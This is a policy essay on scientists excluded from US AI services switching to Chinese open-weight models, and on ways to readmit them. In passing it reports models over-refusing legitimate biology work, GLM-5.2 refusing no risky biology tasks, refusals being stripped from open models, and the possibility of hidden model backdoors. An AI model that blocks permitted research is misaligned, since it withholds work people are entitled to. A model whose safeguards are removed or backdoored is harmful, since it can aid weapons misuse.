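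For safety, the date when open models become good enough to help someone build a weapon matters more than how far they trail the leading models. After that date, the gap hardly matters for that kind of help. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on SecureBio's virology test, higher than every specialist who took it. If open models are less than a year behind, some probably have much of this ability already or will soon. No published score for a Chinese model on the virology test seems to show whether this is so.

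### Safety work in China

A Chinese developer may hold back a model for safety reasons, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, Axios reported that month. It also reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who spoke to eWeek, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay on safety grounds.

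Z.ai's programme resembles the trusted access that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, but it can control only the hosted service. The company acknowledged that it loses control once it releases the weights. The two weeks gave software companies a little time to fix flaws. They would help less with biological risks, because a software update cannot protect a vulnerable population.

Z.ai's documents for its previous model, GLM-5.2, included much less about safety. The company published the model's coding scores but, as CAISI notes, no safeguard test results.

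Independent reviewers also rate some Chinese and Western companies poorly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, the US company xAI and France's Mistral, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". Seven reviewers graded the companies mainly on their public policies and disclosures. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so some of the low marks may reflect missing survey answers. A poor grade also doesn't always mean a poor filter, since xAI's Grok separated harmless from dangerous requests better than any other model in the protein-design test.

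Chinese authorities recognise the danger of open models. The country's leading AI standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find that the framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. Concordia's newsletter reports that a third version appeared in September 2026, and that China's AI regulator warned the same month about risks where AI and biology overlap.

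Researchers have produced technical standards too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models under a framework that includes biological and chemical misuse. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for risks that should halt deployment. CAICT, a government research institute, runs safety assessments and issues certificates. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that companies were invited to register for the assessments, which suggests that they are voluntary.

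None of this has stopped Chinese companies from releasing their strongest models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Their view could change with a more dangerous model, but any new rule would come too late to affect the copies already on people's servers.

### Specialised biological models

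Biologists also use models that predict how proteins fold or design new ones. These mostly don't compete with Claude or Qwen. Epoch AI built a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including a small number of general chatbots. It found that universities had produced the vast majority. Only 3.8 percent were available solely through an API, where the developer can control access. The code for running the model was public for 58 percent.

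Safeguards are rare among the substitute models. Epoch found documented protections for 95 percent of the leading general language models in the database but for only 1.4 percent of the rest. Of all the models, 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment. Most of these models probably need no safeguards. A tool that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, would be little help to a terrorist. But Fattahi (2026), in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

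Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, shows how a university-style project can release its weights and still take precautions. Its developers left out data on viruses that infect humans so that the model would be bad at predicting or designing them. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, also omits some viral and pathogen data. Unlike a filter, this protection remains in every copy of the weights. But as Epoch points out, someone with the missing data can undo it by training the model further. Access to that data is therefore important.

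Country lists and institutional checks at OpenAI and Anthropic don't directly affect who can use these biological tools, but they can affect who can use them well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI agents may increasingly run several biological tools in sequence, from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory work. The forum represents large AI developers.

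SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on nine steps of a dual-use protein design that required the model to use tools such as AlphaFold3. GPT-5.5 refused often on most of the steps, although some refusals contained a usable answer. Its safeguards therefore limit what a user can do with specialised tools that have no safeguards of their own. GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, presents no such obstacle. This limit on specialised tools may be the most important protection that a biologist loses by switching.

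### Whom the lost safeguards would have stopped

Moving researchers from Claude to local models reduces their safeguard coverage, the share of their AI use that passes through working protections. This reduction is harmful only if the protections would have prevented misuse. Suppose barriers divert 10,000 researchers to GLM, two of whom want to cause harm, and that Claude's safeguards would have stopped one of them. The other 9,998 lose filters that could only have hindered their work. A diabetes researcher whose requests are no longer obstructed by a classifier benefits from the switch without any loss to the public.

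The barrier may not be the reason the one dangerous user turns to an unfiltered model. A determined person can choose such a model without being excluded from Claude, and has good reason to. On this reading, the danger comes from the existence of capable open models, and diverting ordinary scientists to them adds very little to it.

People do not always choose the tool that best suits their purpose. One virus researcher in Anthropic's investigation spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models, although stronger open-weight models were free. If habit or convenience keeps some dangerous users on a filtered service, pushing them off it removes a working protection. Safeguards can also slow well-meaning scientists who run reckless experiments, and a university is more likely to employ such a scientist than a terrorist.

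How much either argument matters depends on what the open model can do. When the best downloadable models gave worse biology advice than a textbook, removing their refusals gave an attacker almost no help, and exclusion from Claude withheld real help. As open models improve, each diverted user gets more help without safeguards, and exclusion withholds less. GLM-5.2's science scores suggest that both changes are well under way, but there is still too little evidence on practical laboratory help, which matters most for weapons, to tell how far they have gone.

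## What providers gain by not restricting

Many people in Washington think that China gains influence when foreign laboratories download models such as Qwen, and that American restrictions help it do so. A laboratory that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing, however, and Alibaba may never learn that the laboratory exists. China could still gain if programmers build on its models, governments adopt its technical standards, or customers buy its cloud services and chips. It could also gain research partners for its universities, goodwill for its government, and influence over what people read about politics. A scientist in Tehran who runs Qwen offline contributes to only some of these gains.

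### The House chairs' warning

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made the fullest case for worry in November 2026. Their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had spent seven months examining why US companies use Chinese open-weight models.

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs see the same pattern in AI, where Chinese developers charge little while state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them bear heavy losses. Once customers depend on the models, the developers can change the terms. Some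 new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

China's State Council has stated a similar ambition, calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists influence as only one of five reasons, which also include cheap training methods and a wish to undercut US laboratories' revenue. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, according to Stanford HAI.

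The committees studied three American companies. Each day, Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer discovered it. The committees call these examples "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so they cannot show how common such use is.

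No country list or institutional check kept these companies from using Claude or ChatGPT. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they chose Chinese models because these were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so Airbnb could not download the model even if Anthropic offered it in every country. The chairs' evidence is therefore much stronger against keeping the best US weights private than against refusing service to particular countries or scientists.

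Other critics of US policy also focus on open weights. *Model Panic*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, argues that fear of open models is causing the US to lose ground to China. In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) point out that the US and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models. They recommend that Washington support American open models, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences, none of which requires OpenAI or Anthropic to serve more countries.

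### Developers who build on Chinese models

The best-documented gain is popularity among programmers. Stanford HAI found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for models from US developers. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, puts the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent.

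Programmers also modify models and post the results, which are known as derivatives. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March, and Just Security puts the number at more than 200,000.

Alibaba benefits when outsiders find faults in Qwen, write software for it and teach students to use it. Scientists can do more of this than most users. If a group retrains Qwen on microscope images and publishes the result, other microscopy groups have a reason to start from Qwen too. The commission also describes a feedback loop in which cheap models spread through factories, logistics and robotics and generate real-world data. A developer benefits from that loop only if it receives the data, which it doesn't when users run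 the model locally.

It is less clear whether this popularity will last. An article in Lawfare argues that the country whose models everyone else builds on will gain a compounding advantage, but predicts that users will hedge too carefully for any one country to win outright. DoorDash's experience supports the point about hedging. The company told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months.

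Alibaba could lose its lead as Meta did. Many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Meta's Llama, which was the most downloaded family on Hugging Face until Alibaba's Qwen passed it in September 2025. This gave Meta no lasting hold over those laboratories, which went on to train better models of their own. Scientists also moved away from Llama, as its falling share of research papers shows.

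### Standards and goodwill

In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare it to the development bank that China launched about a decade ago, except that China now offers models instead of loans. They also quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who calls the approach "using technology to carry rules". Zhang thinks countries that take the models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

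Cheung and Wang give no example of a country that has done so. The models also spread largely through an American company, Hugging Face, and under American licences, since the Apache and MIT licences that Alibaba and DeepSeek use originated in the United States. A chemist in Minsk who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face under an Apache licence has not adopted any Chinese standard that would make it harder to use a French model next year. A government could end up adopting Chinese standards if it bought its computers, training and safety rules from China as a package, but the main cause would then be the package rather than the models.

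The gain in goodwill is easier to see. China's foreign ministry promotes open-source AI and "equal rights to develop and use AI", implicitly contrasting them with US export controls and closed models. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, Chinese state media portrayed Washington as restricting access and Beijing as championing openness, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). China itself blocks ChatGPT, but that matters little to an Ethiopian biologist who finds Claude unavailable.

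Goodwill may not change which model people use. In another RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) found that China conducts AI diplomacy with more countries than the United States does, and starts earlier. They doubt that embassies sway everyday users, but think diplomacy may matter for agreements between governments and for large corporate deals. Public universities fall in between, because a ministry may choose the computing system while each scientist chooses which chatbot to use.

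### Cloud services, chips and revenue

Free models can bring in money if they lead users to something the company sells. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider and offers to build Qwen into its customers' systems. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its main language model. Stanford HAI thinks this may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. Huawei sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes China's approach as "full-stack", meaning it runs from chips to finished applications.

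Airbnb and DoorDash, two American companies in the House investigation, said they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States. American distrust of Chinese APIs is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API", so the company had to be open to enter the US market.

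Excluded researchers may be better potential customers for Chinese cloud companies than Airbnb is. Jafarbeklou found that Google's cloud service was closed in Iran, so a laboratory in Tehran that needs more computing power than it owns cannot easily rent it from Google. Alibaba and Huawei face less competition for that laboratory's business if they are willing to serve it. But they might refuse because of US sanctions, and the laboratory may have little to spend.

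Demand for Chinese chips is even more limited. Published weights let Huawei adapt its chips to a model without waiting for the developer's help, which makes the chips more useful. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity remains a constraint. Huawei gains little from extra foreign demand that it cannot meet.

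Licence fees also depend mainly on large businesses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a condition only for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, far above the scale of any university laboratory. The condition requires only that the product credit the model.

### Research ties

A scientist can use Qwen for years without speaking to anyone in China. Joint institutes, shared data and student exchanges create research ties more directly than downloading a model does, and a university can have all three without adopting a Chinese model. Research ties may also come first and lead researchers to use Qwen, as might happen at the University of Camagüey's planned institute.

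Adopting a Chinese model could also lead researchers to collaborate with Chinese colleagues. A Russian group that improves DeepSeek for chemistry might publish with the company's engineers, or send a student to Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Within China, a government policy encourages universities to count open-source work alongside publications when they evaluate researchers. Nobody seems to have measured whether foreign groups that adopt Chinese models later write more papers with Chinese colleagues. Researchers could test this by comparing each group's co-authors before and after its first paper that used Qwen.

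### Control over political answers

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese models spread the Communist Party's ideology abroad without any action by Beijing (CNAS, 2026). To offer a model legally in China, developers must follow the country's content rules, which affect the data they choose and how they train the model. The effects stay in the weights when someone downloads them. CNAS also warns of security flaws and economic dependence.

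Stanford HAI notes that many businesses don't mind the censorship in Chinese models, and that investigators have removed it fairly easily. But removing refusals may not remove every bias. A historian who would notice a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown may not notice that a summary of 5,000 documents leaves out the politically awkward ones, and could carry the error into a published paper.

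The risk depends heavily on the subject. Content rules should make almost no difference to a biologist who asks how saponin breaks open cells, but they matter a lot to a political scientist who uses Qwen to classify newspaper articles about Taiwan. Refusals caused by political control, like those a student in China ran into while doing homework, can also give users a reason to switch providers.

Besides censorship, some people fear backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let someone change a model's behaviour with a secret signal. A developer could in principle add one, but Stanford HAI found no verified evidence that any advanced AI system contains a deliberate backdoor.

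### What a supplier can take away

The comparison with Huawei is a poor one if the concern is leverage. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its manufacturer, which can threaten to withhold them. A downloaded copy of Qwen keeps working whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that an excluded scientist who gained access to Claude would be more exposed to a foreign government's decision than one who had downloaded Qwen.

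Chinese suppliers do have some leverage because they control access to future versions. If new models improve quickly, a laboratory that cannot get the next Qwen falls behind within months. It can switch to another developer's model only if a good one exists, so the suppliers have more leverage if Chinese models are the only strong open ones.

The chairs are more persuasive when they argue that Chinese models are hard to find. An engineer can locate a Huawei radio on a tower, but a company may not know that a product such as Composer 2 contains a Chinese model, which makes the model harder to replace if someone finds a security flaw. This is a security problem for the company, but it gives Beijing no bargaining power if the company can switch once it finds out.

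According to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot, several countries restrict DeepSeek's app over security concerns, and some US government departments have banned Chinese models, although US companies may still use them. These rules make a free chatbot less likely to lead to government contracts, where long-term dependence would matter most.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese models may also become harder to get. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

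The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, explains:

- it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The controls would cover transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and foreign takeovers. They would also cover substantial overseas deployment of a restricted model that the developer has not made public, such as installing it on a foreign customer's servers. Access through apps, websites and APIs would stay exempt, as would technology that is already public. The table shows how 荣 expects the rules to apply to four leading models.

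| Model | Condition it meets | Public weights | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top ten (1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0, from Baidu | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

The exemption protects models that researchers can already download, but not new ones, because their weights are not yet public when the developer decides whether to release them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that developers would still need permission. The top-ten condition would probably apply to any Chinese model good enough to replace Claude for difficult work. Beijing could then delay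 or refuse a release without affecting models already online.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that developers have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared. Stricter rules are also under discussion. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the law scholar Chen Bing to allow unrestricted release of basic models, review the most advanced ones and keep those that bear on national security mostly closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons. Huang's rule could affect the scientists who left Claude because of its biology filter, since it might also bar the release of models that answer their questions.

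Beijing still has good reasons to allow most releases. Liang put China's computing power at 5 percent of America's, and open models let programmers elsewhere help make up for the shortfall. But developers may hold back their best models for their own reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Excluded scientists will probably still have plenty of free Chinese models to choose from, but the best one may not be among them.

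If China restricted new weights but not apps or APIs, its companies could gain influence over the users who stayed. Researchers who now run Qwen themselves could use the newest version only through Alibaba's service, on Alibaba's terms.

### American and European open models

Scientists who want an open-weight model have options besides Chinese ones. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache licence. OpenAI bars ChatGPT in China, Russia and Iran, but anyone there who obtains gpt-oss can run it. Cheung and Wang point out that no current US export rule prohibits publishing weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled closed weights but not published ones, and the government withdrew it before it took effect.

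How well gpt-oss compared with Chinese models depended on the test. In December 2025, 22 Chinese models ranked above the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Only one other non-Chinese model, Mistral Large 3, was in the top 25. But gpt-oss-120b scored 59 on an Artificial Analysis index of ten evaluations, and only three of the Chinese models on that list scored higher. It also has less than a fifth as many parameters as DeepSeek's R1, which makes it much easier for a poor laboratory to run.

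Those results are now a year old, and newer rivals have appeared. In late October 2026, The Next Web reported that France's Mistral had released the weights of Large 4. The model has a trillion parameters, 1.5 times as many as DeepSeek's R1, so few excluded laboratories could run it themselves. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, 11 days after the House chairs wrote that the United States had no competitive open alternative. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

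Ergo therefore weakens the chairs' claim about price but not their claim about performance. Coding scores are weak evidence of whether Ergo can help a microbiologist plan an experiment. Congress may add public support for US open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

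These models could reduce China's influence, but their developers would be unable to monitor local copies, as is already the case with Qwen. A government would judge the same release very differently depending on whether it wanted to compete for users or to monitor dangerous biology.

### How much excluded scientists add

The size of China's gains in the general market depends on the measure. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of global AI workloads at 1 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent a year later. Wang and Siler-Evans found that US services still received about 93 percent of visits to major chatbot sites in August 2025. That left Chinese services with at most about 7 percent, down from 13 percent after DeepSeek launched R1. Both estimates can be right because visits to chatbot sites don't include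 use by businesses that run models in their own software.

DeepSeek had less than a fifth of the chatbot market even in Ethiopia, according to Microsoft's data. Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng said Africans use Chinese models far more than American ones. That may be true of open-weight models, but it does not fit Microsoft's data on chatbots.

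Excluded scientists account for only a small part of this activity. Airbnb alone gives Qwen about 330,000 tasks a day, as many as 16,500 excluded scientists would if each asked 20 questions a day. China has far more scientists than that, but their use of Qwen gives China no new influence abroad. Outside China, most of the scientists whom all three US developers exclude are in Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Syria. Those countries' governments already have close ties with Beijing, so a chatbot probably has little effect on whose side they take.

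Counting scientists understates their importance because many also teach. A professor who builds a course around Qwen may influence hundreds of students, some of whom will later choose software for hospitals and ministries. This influence would matter most in countries that are not already close to China, such as Ethiopia, where Anthropic's absence leaves ChatGPT as the main American rival. The effect would take years to appear, and the professor could switch to Ergo or Mistral next term.

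## Ways to admit excluded researchers, and what the evidence says of each

To bring excluded researchers back, a developer has to admit them and offer them something better than the model they can download. Some researchers are harder to admit than others. The virologist in Taiwan who complained on OpenAI's forum can use ChatGPT, but has no institutional account through which to apply for trusted access. A hypothetical biologist at a small Brazilian university may have no university lawyer or security officer to accept OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could admit both by changing its own rules, but a scientist in Iran also faces US sanctions, which OpenAI cannot change.

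### Supervised access with lighter checks

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) proposes that checks on users should depend on how dangerous a tool is and how much access the user gets. It covers specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, but a chatbot developer could apply the same scheme.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through a supervised API |
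|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

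To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must also show a reason for access go through a stricter identity check, such as a video call, and show a connection to science, for example through publications or conferences. Only people who want to download the riskiest models must document a project, perhaps with a grant or a colleague who can confirm the plans.

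The API column is more lenient because the host keeps control of the model and can monitor its use. An API can also widen access in practice, because the host supplies the computing power and the user needs less technical skill. This gives a laboratory that can't afford a server for GLM a reason to return to a monitored service.

A university ID and some publications would probably be enough for the Taiwanese virologist and the Brazilian biologist to pass even the level 4 check for API use. OpenAI's current terms require much more of the employer, even though OpenAI already hosts ChatGPT and can supervise its use.

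Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not just automated checks, to judge what applicants submit. This would help a biologist whose university has a poor website, but it would add to the money already spent on computing.

The framework doesn't remove sanctions, so a US host would still have to turn the Iranian scientist away. An interviewee also warned that international users might not trust a platform run by the US government. A host outside the United States might have more freedom. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has promised broad and equitable access to its own biological AI tools, but it is unclear from that promise whether Iranians could use them.

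The claim that supervised access would widen use rests on interviews and a workshop, with no trial on real applicants. It also assumes that developers would agree to host their tools. An academic at the University of Virginia objects in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward open code and weights, and that most would not value a restricted release in the same way. Universities make most specialised biology models, so this incentive could keep many of them freely downloadable whatever NTI recommends.

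### Institutions that vouch for their scientists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system modelled on banks' duty to verify customers and watch for suspicious transactions. A researcher would apply through a university, company or institute, which would confirm the person's identity and purpose. The model's host would keep a list of trusted institutions and rely on their checks. It would then screen the model's output and follow each user's behaviour over time. If a user generated sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer would probably let the work continue if the user had declared an interest in influenza vaccines, but would look more closely if the declared interest was mitochondria.

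The Taiwanese virologist's university has no budget for an OpenAI account, but it might be willing to sign a letter. Institutions could also sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers, which would give biologists without an employer a way to get access.

A university that repeatedly sponsors people who cause trouble could lose access for everyone, so a cautious administrator has good reason to refuse outsiders. Feldman and colleagues would treat such a refusal as a sign that the person may be risky. If three universities turned down an independent biologist because nobody had time to read the paperwork, the biologist would still look more suspicious.

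Each host decides which institutions to trust. Suggested signs that an institution is trustworthy include a biosafety committee, federally funded research and an existing relationship with the host. A small Brazilian university might have only the committee. Under this proposal, the Brazilian biologist might get past OpenAI's application form but could still be excluded if their university isn't on OpenAI's list of trusted universities.

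Hosts would also share lists of people and institutions they had banned, so that nobody could just move to another platform. This would make justified bans more effective, but it would also do much more harm to anyone banned by mistake. A researcher shut out by every participating host could still use downloadable models, which Feldman and colleagues admit bypass the whole system. They respond that developers should not release powerful biological tools openly, but that would not affect general models, such as Qwen and GLM, that people have already downloaded.

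For Iran, the proposal would have hosts refuse anyone on US government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted entities. An Iranian chemist may be on none of these lists, but the sanctions apply to the whole country. Passing the check wouldn't change what a US company may legally provide to the chemist, even if a university in Tehran vouched for them.

### Checks on individual scientists

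Researchers on OpenAI's forum suggest simpler ways to admit researchers. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the Taiwanese virologist proposes that OpenAI ask for a staff ID, an institutional email address and a website. The US immunology student wants a yearly review of transcripts, grant numbers and published papers, along with a background check and a questionnaire. The student concedes that background checks would be easy for US citizens and apologises to colleagues abroad.

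OpenAI already runs similar checks for another purpose. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the company's offer, expanded on 23 November 2026, of three free ChatGPT Plus seats for up to a year. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution in a supported country, and must have published in their field in the past three years. They sign in with an institutional email address. Biology is an eligible field, but the published terms do not offer looser biology filters, so the virologist might get a free account and still not get an answer about enteroviruses.

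Anthropic treats security researchers more flexibly than biologists. According to its *Real time cyber safeguards*, people on ordinary paid plans can apply for one of the three tiers of its cyber programme. Its strongest biology model is for vetted organisations. Anthropic does give each biology project a biosecurity review when researchers apply for research credits. But that review happens once, and a biologist with fuller access could change projects afterwards, so Anthropic would also need to keep monitoring the account.

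Individual checks would suit the Taiwanese virologist best. They would also suit the Brazilian biologist if the reviewers accepted papers in Portuguese and allowed for publication gaps of more than three years, which a heavy teaching load can cause. The Iranian scientist could meet every scientific condition and still be refused access because of location.

These checks are much better at stopping impostors than at stopping scientists who work for a state. The researcher in Anthropic's bird flu case worked in what Anthropic calls a "credible institutional context" and might well have had the documents to prove it. A novice with no training would find such documents harder to fake. Individual verification is therefore most useful against less-skilled attackers, the group that many security experts worry about most.

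### Controls on dangerous data

Another approach would leave most users alone and restrict the data that makes biological models dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.
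- BDL-2 covers traits such as the range of hosts a virus can infect, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment.
- BDL-4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

Higher levels would have stricter controls. For BDL-3 and BDL-4, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing system and receive only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. The rules would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

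Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The DNA model Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, as its developers intended. When some of the researchers behind the data-level proposal retrained it on those viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. This result supports withholding data, but anyone can repeat the experiment with sequences that are already public, which is the proposal's main gap. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and spread. If that approach keeps improving, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve less.

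This is the only response that could make a downloaded model less dangerous. It would not bring researchers back to Claude, but it could reduce the harm when they stay away, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it would make open release safer. The benefit is probably much smaller for chatbots than for specialised models, because a chatbot learns biology largely from papers and textbooks, which the proposal would leave open.

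The proposal would mainly burden virologists. If the laboratory in Taiwan measured how enterovirus variants evade immunity, its new data might belong in BDL-3, and the virologist could face restrictions on data as well as on chatbots. The Brazilian biologist would notice little change unless the work involved viruses. The Iranian scientist would keep access to open models but would probably struggle to get approval for restricted data held in the United States. Iran could also produce its own data outside the system. The rules are still only proposed, and their success depends on every country with major biological laboratories adopting similar ones.

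### What a company can change alone

The table shows how each response would probably affect the three researchers if a US company or institution ran it.

| Response | Virologist in Taiwan | Biologist in Brazil | Scientist in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised API, with checks that depend on risk | Would probably get in | Would probably get in | Sanctions still apply |
| Institutional vouching | Gets in if the university agrees and the host trusts it | Depends on whether the host trusts a little-known university | Sanctions still apply, even with a sponsor |
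| Individual verification | Would probably get in | Gets in with recent publications | Could pass the scientific checks but not the location check |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Same chatbot access, possible limits on new virus data | Little change | Keeps open models, probably cannot use restricted data |

No sanctions law requires OpenAI to demand a named insider-threat officer from a university in Taiwan or Brazil. The company could accept individuals now, though it would have to do more reviewing and would run a greater risk of mistakes. It could also keep its present rules for the most dangerous topics and relax them for questions like the virologist's.

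Companies have less freedom to decide who can use their most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that after the export controls of June 2026, the company first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with government approval. A verified Brazilian biologist could lose access to such a model overnight without any decision by Anthropic.

Other US institutions also exclude people from sanctioned countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security limits its biosecurity fellowship to people from countries without US embargoes or sanctions (*Apply to the ELBI Fellowship*), so an Iranian scientist who wanted training in preventing the misuse of biology would be ineligible. If the US Treasury clearly stated that its exemption for internet and educational tools covers AI assistants, that would probably improve access for Iranians more than any new way of checking credentials,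 though the legal costs and Iran's own internet restrictions would remain.

### The case for keeping the barriers

Anthropic argues for a stricter conclusion from its investigations, that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". A filter that uses only the content of a dual-use request must either block useful work or allow some dangerous work. Anthropic therefore wants to know who the user is, which institution backs them and what they have asked before.

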